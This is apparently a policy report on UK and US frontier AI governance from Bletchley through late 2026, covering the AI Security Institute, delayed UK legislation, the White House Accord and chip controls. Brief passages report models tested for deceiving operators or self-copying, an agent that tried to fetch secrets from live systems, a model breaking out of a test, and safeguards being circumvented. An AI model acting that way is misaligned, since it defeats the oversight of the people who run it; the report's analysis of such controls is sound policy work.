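Sunak gave the papers the most publicity. He called them "a stark warning" and went through the main dangers they described, from chemical weapons to the loss of human control, before announcing the institute. After the summit, the chair's summary described the discussion paper as "an initial step" towards a shared understanding. The UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a ministerial statement, listed the paper and the Taskforce's demonstrations as the two things that had informed attendees. A minister later went further, claiming that the government's reports had "laid the groundwork" for an international agreement.

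All of these people spoke for the government that wrote the papers. Neither the Declaration nor the statement on testing, which other governments also had to accept, mentions the papers.

In its *AI Safety Summit* (2023) summary of earlier meetings with businesses, academics and campaigners, the UK government also thanked participants for views that had "helped shape" the discussions, and the ministerial statement said much the same. Because the government gave credit so widely, its thanks are little help in working out whose contribution mattered. The citations do show that ministers found the papers useful for explaining their policy.

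### Safety policies and the agreement on testing

On 27 October the government published a companion paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which collected practices that developers could use to reduce the dangers described in the discussion paper. These included testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting their weights from theft, and letting outsiders report flaws. Another was responsible capability scaling, in which a developer decides in advance what level of risk would make it add safeguards or stop.

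Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their own safety policies the same day. According to the ministerial statement, the government had encouraged them to publish, and they did so in response to the companion paper. They could not have written the policies after the paper came out that morning, so they must have seen a draft or received a request earlier. The government's encouragement is the simpler explanation. At the summit, the roundtable chaired by the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, concluded that these policies needed to improve within "months, not years" and could not replace government standards.

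The next day, a smaller group, including ten countries, the European Union and leading AI companies from the United States, Britain and France, discussed testing. China had agreed to the Declaration but was not in this group. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants accepted that developers and governments shared responsibility for testing new models for serious risks before and after release. Governments "plan" to build the expertise for this and to share results where they safely can.

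Ministers described this agreement in stronger terms than its text supports. The chair's summary says that participants agreed to "state-led testing" before release and that companies would support independent tests of their next models. The joint statement contains no promise by a company to hand over a model, and it does not specify how long a test should last or whether a bad result should delay a release. The companies may have said more at the meeting, but the public had no written commitment to hold them to.

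The companies made more specific promises in May 2024, at the next summit in Seoul. Sixteen of them, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France, and to state what level of severe risk it would consider intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The commitments were still voluntary, and each company chose its own limit. A company could keep its promise by stopping at a model that helps a biology student make a dangerous virus, but a less cautious one could also keep it by stopping only at a model that can run the whole project for a beginner.

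The idea behind these commitments appeared in the Bletchley preparations but not in the discussion paper. The programme of 16 October had already listed risk thresholds and "pre-commitments to specific risk mitigations" as topics for participants to discuss. The discussion paper contributed at most the background argument that competition gives developers too little reason to invest in safety.

### What the institute was for

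Sunak announced the institute on 26 October, and it opened a week later. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) presented it to the House of Lords as a more permanent structure for the Taskforce. Ian Hogarth stayed on as chair, the Taskforce's researchers became the first staff, and its advisers went on to advise the institute. The Taskforce's other jobs, such as finding uses for AI in public services, stayed with the ministry.

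In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the ministry gave the institute the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It had three functions:

- to test advanced AI systems,
- to carry out and support research on safety,
- to pass information between companies, governments, researchers and the public.

The first tests were to cover abilities that could help criminals or terrorists, effects on society such as bias and manipulation, weaknesses in a system's safeguards, and signs that people might lose control of it. For loss of control, testers would check whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people tried to intervene.

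The ministry hoped the institute's test results would give governments and companies an early warning, but the institute was not a regulator and had no power to act on what it found. It took no responsibility for decisions to release a model. It also did not intend to certify any system as safe, because tests can miss dangerous abilities.

The institute's access to models depended on the companies' goodwill. They had pledged the Taskforce "priority access", but the ministry wrote only that it would "seek" the same for the institute. It did not say whether testers would get a model's weights or could only send it questions, or what would happen if a company refused. After release, the institute could test a closed model as any customer could and download an open-weight one. It needed the developer's permission most before release, when testing can do the most good.

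The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all welcomed the institute in the UK government's press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Their support is consistent with the institute's limited powers, since it could request access to models but not require it. The release also announced partnerships with Singapore and the new American institute.

The founding document passes all three checks for influence, at least in its account of the risks. It came out after the discussion paper, cites it by name and repeats parts of it almost word for word. For example, both documents say that frontier models can "contain and magnify biases ingrained in the data they are trained on" and that AI can "cheaply generate realistic content which can falsely portray people and events". Both came from the same ministry, so an official may simply have reused a colleague's text.

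The evidence that the paper led to the institute is much weaker. The paper did offer a reason to create one, noting that outside checks on models were important and that there was "little government capacity" for them. But Sunak announced the institute a day after the paper's release, and the press release said the Taskforce had already spent four months building a team that could evaluate models. The government was making permanent a body that already did this work, and the paper helped explain why.

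### The complaint about distant risks

Many critics thought the government was focused on the wrong risks. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported experts' view that it gave too much attention to catastrophic but speculative risks and too little to the harm AI was already doing. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Academy responds to Prime Minister's speech on AI* was milder, welcoming the institute but asking for action on "real short-term risks" as well as longer-term ones. After the summit, *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, agreed that the event had put long-term risks first but still judged it a substantive contribution to AI governance.

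Some critics objected to the word "frontier" itself. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that left existing models out of regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. He was responding in July 2023 to four AI companies, which had defined frontier models as those that exceed the most advanced existing ones, a definition that excludes every model already on the market. Strait's objection applies less to the British definition, which covered models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones and so included GPT-4 and its closest rivals. It still left out older and simpler systems, such as software that sorts job applications, which can also treat people unfairly.

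The government replied that it took present harms seriously but that other forums were already dealing with them. In its introduction to the summit, it named the G7, the Council of Europe and its own white paper on regulation, and said it wanted to avoid duplicating their work. It could also cite the discussion paper's section on societal harms and the fourth roundtable. The chair's summary describes work on frontier risks and on existing harms as "not mutually exclusive".

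This is a good defence of the papers but a weaker one of the summit. Only one of the four roundtables on risk dealt with society as a whole, and the government had said it would concentrate on misuse and loss of control. Ministers' time is limited, so putting one subject first pushes others back, even if nobody denies their importance. The complaint that everything on the agenda was distant is less convincing. Criminals were already using AI for fraud and phishing in 2023, and Annex B ranked such digital risks highest. Of the summit's two priorities, only loss of control was clearly a concern about future systems.

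The dispute also suggests that the discussion paper did not guide the summit's priorities. If it had, societal harms should have been added to misuse and loss of control, but the two priorities from September were still in place in November.

### Which outcomes the papers plausibly shaped

Without the papers, the summit would very probably have had the same agenda and the government would have opened the same institute. The Declaration would have changed little, if at all. The companies would still have published their policies and discussed testing, because officials had been preparing for both through other channels.

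The papers may have influenced the international scientific report more. Sunak proposed that report in the speech in which he presented the papers, but he said it was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, so the idea did not come from them. Still, the discussion paper was an example of what he wanted, a review of the evidence without policy advice, and one of its reviewers, Yoshua Bengio, went on to chair the international report. The minister's claim about groundwork is therefore believable, but somewhat generous, because no other government is on record as saying that the papers persuaded it to take part.

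## Why did the UK promise binding rules and delay them?

In 2024 the Labour Party promised to regulate the developers of the most powerful AI models by law. By December 2026 it had governed for more than two years without introducing a bill to do so. Ministers said that policy should follow the evidence and that AI should help the economy grow. Others have suggested further reasons, such as relations with Washington and the fear of losing access to new models, but the evidence for those is weaker.

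### From waiting to a promise

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had chosen to test the models before regulating them. In his speech before the Bletchley summit, Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. In February 2024, the government accepted in its response to the consultation on its white paper that every country would need AI laws once people understood the risks better.

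Labour went further in its 2024 election manifesto. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quotes the manifesto's promise of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Most of those companies were American, so regulating them would cost British business little, which may have made the promise easier to give.

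Labour won, and the July 2024 King's Speech, which set out the new government's plans for legislation, contained one line on the subject. According to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*, the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. This was already weaker than the manifesto, since it committed ministers to looking for a suitable law and did not name a bill.

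### The missed dates

According to the same article, an opinion piece from March 2026, people expected a draft bill at the end of 2024 and a consultation in late autumn 2025, and neither had appeared by the spring of 2026. Yet the government had indicated that frontier AI needed primary legislation, meaning a new act of Parliament.

In January 2026 Lord Hunt asked in the House of Lords what plans the government had to regulate superintelligent AI, meaning AI that is smarter than humans. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records that the minister, Baroness Lloyd, began by saying that people still disagreed about how to define such AI and whether anyone could build it. According to Westminster Brief, the government defended its approach in that exchange by saying it "is bearing great fruit", because the institute was publishing findings that everyone could use. One finding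 was that AI capabilities had risen sharply over the previous 18 months.

The next King's Speech, in May 2026, again contained no AI bill. Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) called the bill "conspicuous in its absence". The speech did include a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let companies test new products, including AI, under controlled conditions where existing rules slowed them down.

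While the government delayed, backbenchers proposed their own rules. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment by the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would have let ministers shut down British data centres in an AI emergency. Eleven MPs supported it. By mid-September the government had rejected the idea, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Sobel then introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban superintelligent AI, but bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support.

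Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and reorganised the departments responsible for AI. The technology department, which had sponsored the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, ceased to exist, and the culture department took over the bill. A lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons worried about continuity in the team behind the bill. The reorganisation could explain some delay after July 2026, but the first date for a draft AI bill had passed more than eighteen months before it.

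### The institute's new name

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI.

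In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the institute's new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He argued that its staff, as scientists, should not decide what counts as discrimination. He also said they would keep studying how AI could undermine human control, so the institute did not drop the most speculative risk in the UK papers.

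The department quoted him as saying that the institute's work "won't change". That was only partly true, because the UK government had included bias in the institute's original remit. Its legal position did stay the same, and it still had no statutory power to see a model.

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. When an opposition leader asked Burnham about this in the Commons, he replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to reduce them, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The Cabinet Office said that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Neither reply covered what the government could do if a company withheld a model.

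The government responded the following month with more money. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported an additional £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a laboratory that would use AI to detect biological threats. With more staff and computers, the institute can test more models, but only those that developers agree to share.

### The clause in the cyber bill

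Ministers did take one step towards binding rules. Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported in early September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. On 19 October they proposed a narrower measure, a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause was meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would set the details through secondary legislation after consulting industry.

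Accounts of the clause differ. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes much wider powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and punish those that refuse. She adds that the bill could cover a developer merely because an energy company or data centre used its model.

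Smith argued against the clause and read it as broadly as possible. Miller, whose company HelmGuard monitors AI agents, thought the clause too weak, but the triggering condition he quotes matches the stated purpose. The clause is therefore best understood as a power to investigate after something has gone wrong. The secondary legislation will partly determine how far an investigation could go. Neither writer mentions a power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

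Such a power would not cover Miller's own example, in which one of HelmGuard's agents tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems and its defences stopped the attempt. Since no incident followed, the company would have no duty to report it. Miller also points out that a company cannot lose oversight it never had. When MPs debated the clause in November, Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what it would cover, and the minister said he might have to write to her.

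In the Lords, Lord Tarassenko had proposed amendments on statutory powers for the institute, while Lord Birt wanted a single regulator for cyber resilience. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that the government resisted the single regulator. The bill was still not law at the start of December.

### *Guardrails for Growth*

On 18 November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth* (HC 689), which called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the committee found that the institute depends on voluntary cooperation because no law on frontier AI supports its work.

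Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But each company sets its own threshold for what is unsafe and judges its own models against it. Former employees described commercial pressure and said that contracts and financial arrangements discourage staff from raising concerns. Gladstone had heard similar complaints from anonymous sources almost three years earlier.

The committee listed ten gaps. The table pairs each with the part of its proposals that comes closest to filling it.

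| Gap | Proposal |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harm or risk thresholds | Ministers decide, using evidence from the institute |
| No legal power to access models | Developers must give independent evaluators meaningful access |
| No independent check of developers' safety claims | The regulator can require one |
| Weak controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | The regulator can pause high-risk training and testing |
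| No compulsory safety assessment before high-risk systems are deployed | Developers must back up their claims, and again after major changes |
| No compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses | Compulsory incident reporting |
| No power to halt unsafe development or deployment | The regulator can delay or forbid deployment and suspend services |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | The power to forbid deployment, used in advance |
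| Unclear liability and redress | Clear responsibility across the supply chain and routes to compensation |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Protected channels for raising concerns |

The October clause mainly concerns the second and sixth gaps, and it applies only after an incident. The committee wanted rules that apply while a company is still developing a system. If the regulator it wanted had existed in 2026, that regulator could have required a check, before a risky test began, of how the developer contained its agents.

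The regulator would be separate from the institute. The institute would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, and the regulator would enforce that limit. Companies may show more to testers who cannot fine them, but a second public body would have to compete for the few people who understand frontier models.

These powers come close to licensing, but according to SCL, a developer could go ahead with a model unless the regulator intervened. Even if ministers accepted the plan at once, the next parliamentary session would probably not begin before spring 2027, almost three years after the election.

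### Burnham and the institute's letter

The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office. On 30 November 2026 he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point.

He relied on a letter from the institute, which he asked it to publish. The institute wrote that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months" and that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but "remain[ed] highly uncertain".

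The letter clearly influenced what Burnham said, since he read its conclusion aloud. Its effect on his priorities is harder to separate from that of a cyberattack that had just forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline. Burnham said there was evidence that the attackers had used AI. One commentator in The Week's round-up thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get his full attention.

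In 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, the government set out four "guardrails" for an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which Burnham hopes to conclude while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027:

- humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in,
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly,
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks,
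- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He would also chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and the institute would publish proposals for international standards. There was no AI bill. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help.

The first three guardrails overlap with much of the committee's list of gaps, but they are framed as principles for other countries to agree to. Twelve days earlier, the committee had warned that work on an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the G20 summit in November 2027. He had also conceded that the existing approach might not always be enough, according to Cyprus Mail.

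### Reasons for the delay

Sunak argued that rules should wait for evidence, and this is the best-documented reason for the delay. Baroness Lloyd's answer in January 2026 is consistent with that reason, and in September the Cabinet Office still spoke of policy "grounded in the evidence". The position was reasonable in 2023, but it is harder to defend now that the government's own institute has warned that safety techniques may prove inadequate. However, the institute's evidence is about the danger and does not establish that a particular law would reduce it.

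There is good evidence that the government prioritised growth, but less evidence that this caused the delay. Kyle said in Munich that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", and the bill that ministers did announce in May 2026 was meant to remove obstacles for business. But Kyle also argued that companies will use AI only if they trust it, and the Commons committee started from the same idea and concluded that Britain needed a regulator.

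LabourList's article blames the delay on "competing priorities" but does not identify them. Its author wrote as a Labour insider and supports a ban on superintelligence. The explanation is plausible because parliamentary time is limited and, until the summer of 2026, most voters had seen little sign of the risks the bill would address.

Smith argues against the October clause on the grounds that Britain could lose access to models, but she does not claim that this fear caused the earlier delays. She writes that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, and cites GovAI research that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. These figures give her limited support, because Britain had no frontier AI law that could have caused its 7 per cent. Even if the EU's AI rules explained the whole difference between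 the two, they would account for only four releases in a hundred. The fear could still have influenced ministers, particularly since the institute also needs the companies' goodwill.

The case that pressure from Washington delayed the bill rests mostly on timing. Kyle renamed the institute and took bias off its agenda less than four weeks after President Trump revoked Biden's AI order. But the first date for a draft bill, the end of 2024, passed after Trump won the election and before he took office. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report, contrasts Burnham's warning with Trump's dismissal of guardrails but does not connect Trump to the missing bill. Burnham was by then willing to disagree with Trump in public and still did not announce a bill. This is somewhat weaker support for Washington as the main cause, though a law with penalties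 for American companies would provoke Washington more than a speech would.

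## Which of the action plan's proposals did Washington adopt, drop or revive?

By December 2026 the US government had taken measures that resembled most of Gladstone's proposals, but nearly all were weaker than Gladstone had proposed, and some predated its plan. Officials could test an unreleased model only if its developer agreed, and the safeguards companies accepted in September 2026 were voluntary. The main binding measure was controls on advanced chips, which Washington had tightened, loosened and begun to tighten again.

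The table covers the plan's main proposals except licensing and the compute cap. A measure counts as older than the plan if it came before 26 February 2024, when Gladstone delivered the plan.

| Proposal | Nearest federal measure | Date of measure | Outcome by December 2026 | Older than the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Observatory to monitor advanced AI | US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | November 2023 | Adopted in weaker form | Yes |
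| Compulsory interim safeguards | White House Accord | September 2026 | Adopted in weaker form | No |
| Interagency AI Safety Task Force | Super Intelligence Force | October 2026 | Adopted in weaker form | No |
| Warning signs and contingency plans | Incident-response proposals in the White House's own plan | July 2025 | Adopted in weaker form, mainly on paper | No |
| Money for safety research | Proposals on interpretability and control in the same plan | July 2025 | Adopted in weaker form | No |
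| Safety and security standards | NIST's voluntary risk framework, later work by CAISI | January 2023 | Adopted in weaker form | Yes |
| Civil and criminal liability | No new federal law | – | Not adopted | – |
| Emergency powers over AI | Temporary export control on one Anthropic model | June 2026 | Not adopted; officials used export controls instead | No |
| Ban on publishing powerful models' weights | White House support for open weights | July 2025 | Not adopted | No |
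| Controls on advanced chips | Commerce Department export rules | October 2022 | Adopted, partly reversed, partly revived | Yes |
| Supply-chain regime with allies | Pax Silica, a partnership on chips, minerals and AI infrastructure | Second summit June 2026 | Adopted in weaker form | No |
| International AI Agency | Joint testing with the UK institute | 2024 onwards | Not adopted | No |

Governments often fail to carry out even their own plans in full. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) audited the 103 recommendations in the White House plan of July 2025. By late August 2026 the administration had completed a public output for seven of them and partly carried out 54. Work was in progress on nine, and the auditors could not verify the other 33 from public sources. A contractor's proposals were unlikely to fare better when its client had disclaimed the views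 in them.

### From safety institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, within NIST, in early November 2023, during the Bletchley summit. Gladstone delivered its plan almost four months later, so the finished plan could not have prompted the institute's creation, although officials had been hearing from Gladstone's founders since 2021.

In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, and to work with it on testing methods and ways to reduce risks. The agreements gave the institute no power to delay a model's release. It then joined the British institute in testing an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

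Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025. He complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he kept the voluntary agreements and the tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The following month, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* also directed CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

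CAISI has since published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and worked with the UK institute on a preliminary assessment of the cyber abilities of a third, Kimi K3. The Wilson Center saw this as a sign that CAISI was testing models regularly, but found no public evidence of how other agencies used the results when they bought AI systems or protected infrastructure.

CAISI also has voluntary agreements with major developers to test their models for national security risks before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Cooper, Cease and colleagues wrote in *New AI Executive Order* (June 2026) that CAISI had recently expanded these agreements. They thought a company that refused a test could face criticism if its model later harmed national security. That gives developers some reason to cooperate, but a much weaker one than a fine would.

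Harris and colleagues wanted an AI Observatory to keep the government's view of the whole field current and reliable. CAISI can examine models that developers share with it or that anyone can use or download. But it would learn little about a company that kept its best model for internal use, or about how many chips a developer had bought. Biden's reporting rule would have supplied some of this information, but Trump revoked the order behind it.

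### The order of June 2026

Trump's Executive Order 14409 added a second route for the government to see new models. He gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set it up. It has five steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified set of tests for models' cyber abilities.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
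3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets this definition.
4. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government may together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be earlier than the public release. For example, a developer that wants a bank and a power company to have a model from 1 October could give the government access at the beginning of September. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing the partners. Early access could be valuable to a company that sells security software, so the choice affects competition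 as well as safety.

The definition depends on what a model can do, whereas Biden's reporting rule depended on how much compute was used to train it. Cooper and colleagues thought this could signal a change in how the government judges models. A test of abilities can catch a small, efficient model that a compute threshold would miss. But the agencies need a model to test, so they cannot use the definition to decide in advance whether a training run is dangerous. The definition also covers only cyber abilities, so it would exclude a model that helped people make biological weapons but was poor at hacking.

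Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass them, a risk Harris and colleagues had warned about. But Davis Wright Tremaine noted that secrecy also lets the government widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public. The firm asked whether officials might use the review period to extract concessions from developers, which would make the system less voluntary in practice.

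Trump's advisers had already weakened the order before he signed it. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the draft from May allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order added the commerce secretary, acting through NIST, to the consultation. This could help CAISI, which is part of NIST, contribute its experience even though the NSA decides which models are covered.

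Trump stated that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use the section to require licences, but Congress can still create them, and officials keep their powers under other laws. According to the Wilson Center, the administration temporarily used export controls the same month to limit foreigners' access to an Anthropic model, after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards.

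### What officials did with the order

CISA was the first to act, issuing a binding directive on 10 June on how civilian agencies should deal with software flaws, now that AI helps attackers find and exploit them faster. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* called this the clearest enforceable measure for civilian agencies issued after the order. The directive does not bind AI developers.

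The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was finished and that companies would discuss it at a meeting the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). But the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). It had still not published the framework as of 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

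The order counts as adopting the plan's monitoring proposal in weaker form, but outsiders cannot tell how much weaker because the review procedure is not public. They don't know how long a review usually lasts, what happens when a model does badly, or whether a developer can leave halfway through. Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since publishing them would help developers and attackers prepare, but they have less reason to conceal the procedure.

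### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred term for advanced AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its text. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- monitoring of models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, with controls to stop them from hacking other systems in unintended ways,
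- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and that someone fixes any problems,
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment,
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both and oversees repairs.

The Accord goes further than the June order. It applies while a company is still training a model, covers biological and chemical dangers as well as cyber ones, and deals with models that act against their developers' intentions. Its promise about unintended hacking fits the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when a model broke out of a test.

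Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the Accord is not a law and does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method. One company's auditor might check that its monitoring software is switched on, while another's might run an agent in a sealed network to see whether the software catches it. Both companies could say an independent evaluator had assessed their controls, but only the second would have learned whether they work. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to write standards, which could narrow such differences. They also accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

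The Accord most closely matches the action plan's interim safeguards. Harris and colleagues wanted the executive branch to impose these but proposed voluntary compliance as a fallback, so Trump in effect took the weaker option two and a half years later. Harris and colleagues preferred compulsion because of competition between developers, a problem the Accord does not solve. A company that skimps on audits may still gain time on its rivals, and developers that did not sign have made no promise.

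### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump created a task force to coordinate the government's work on advanced AI and appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's head of research. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the task force would consult consumers, religious organisations, companies and others.

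The task force held its first meeting in mid-October. Clayton said it had agreed on a way to make sure companies carry out the Accord, according to the conservative outlet RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The members also asked the President's science advisers to study three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. The task force told AI laboratories to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

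Much of this resembles the action plan's interagency AI Safety Task Force, which would have coordinated and overseen the interim safeguards. But Gladstone's task force would have supervised compulsory rules, while Clayton's follows up on voluntary promises. Its charter also requires it to prevent overregulation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton's task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do. Its recommendations are due in early 2027 and could still change which proposals Washington adopts.

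### Planning, research and liability

The White House's July 2025 plan covered some of the preparation that Harris and colleagues had recommended. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) welcomed its proposals to improve the government's response to AI incidents, support research on interpreting and controlling models, and have CAISI help set standards. Bullock also praised the plan's attention to laboratory security, which Gladstone's sources had described as too weak to stop a determined thief.

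Incident response is only part of what Harris and colleagues meant by preparedness, which also included agreeing on warning signs in advance. A team that is good at containing a cyberattack may still not know which earlier developments should have alerted it. The study by the President's science advisers could supply some of these warning signs, but the task force commissioned it only in October 2026.

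Washington did not follow the plan on liability. According to Asianet Newsable, Clayton said on 30 September 2026 that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws, together with the Justice Department and other agencies, could deal with harm from AI. Existing law may well be enough when a faulty product injures its buyer, but it is less clear who is liable when a stranger removes a model's safeguards and uses it to attack a hospital. Harris and colleagues wanted Congress to decide how far responsibility extends along the supply chain in such cases.

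In the June order, Trump did tell the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This enforces existing criminal law against hackers, whereas the plan also proposed penalties for developers. Those penalties had not become law, but in November 2026 the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, published a roadmap that called for AI liability rules and compulsory incident reporting, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

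### Chip controls

Washington was already restricting exports of advanced chips when Gladstone won its contract. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell chips to China if they combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions of its chips for China with slower connections. In October 2023 the department dropped the test of connection speed, so the controls covered those versions too.

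Officials mainly wanted these rules to keep advanced computing from China's military, while Harris and colleagues wanted the action plan to slow the spread of dangerous AI to anyone. The same measure can serve both aims when the buyer is Chinese, but the aims can require different measures when the buyer is an American company or an ally.

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department came closer to the plan's aim with a rule on "AI diffusion". The rule would have required licences to export advanced chips to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could still buy them with few restrictions, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and China remained largely shut out. The rule also covered the weights of the most powerful closed models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind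 the rule and not enforce it.

In December 2025, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues describe records showing that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 to Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba. None of these chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted its H200 shipments to China.

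The plan's idea of a breakout timeline helps to show how large these approvals were. Suppose, as before, that an equivalent of GPT-4 takes 2 × 10^25 operations and that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Tencent's 150,000 chips would together perform 6 × 10^19 operations per second and could finish the training in

2 × 10^25 ÷ (6 × 10^19) ≈ 3.3 × 10^5 seconds,

or just under four days. In their example, Harris and colleagues had aimed for 18 months. A real training run would take longer, because it is hard to keep so many chips working efficiently together. But GPT-4 was also three years old by then, and a government that still wanted an 18-month delay for such a model would not have approved sales on this scale.

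The basic structure of the 2022 and 2023 chip controls survived under Trump, but officials became more willing to grant licences. The Wilson Center wrote in August 2026 that Trump had yet to make major revisions to Biden-era chip controls. That is reasonable only as a description of the 2022 and 2023 rules, and it is hard to reconcile with the end of the diffusion rule and the H200 approvals.

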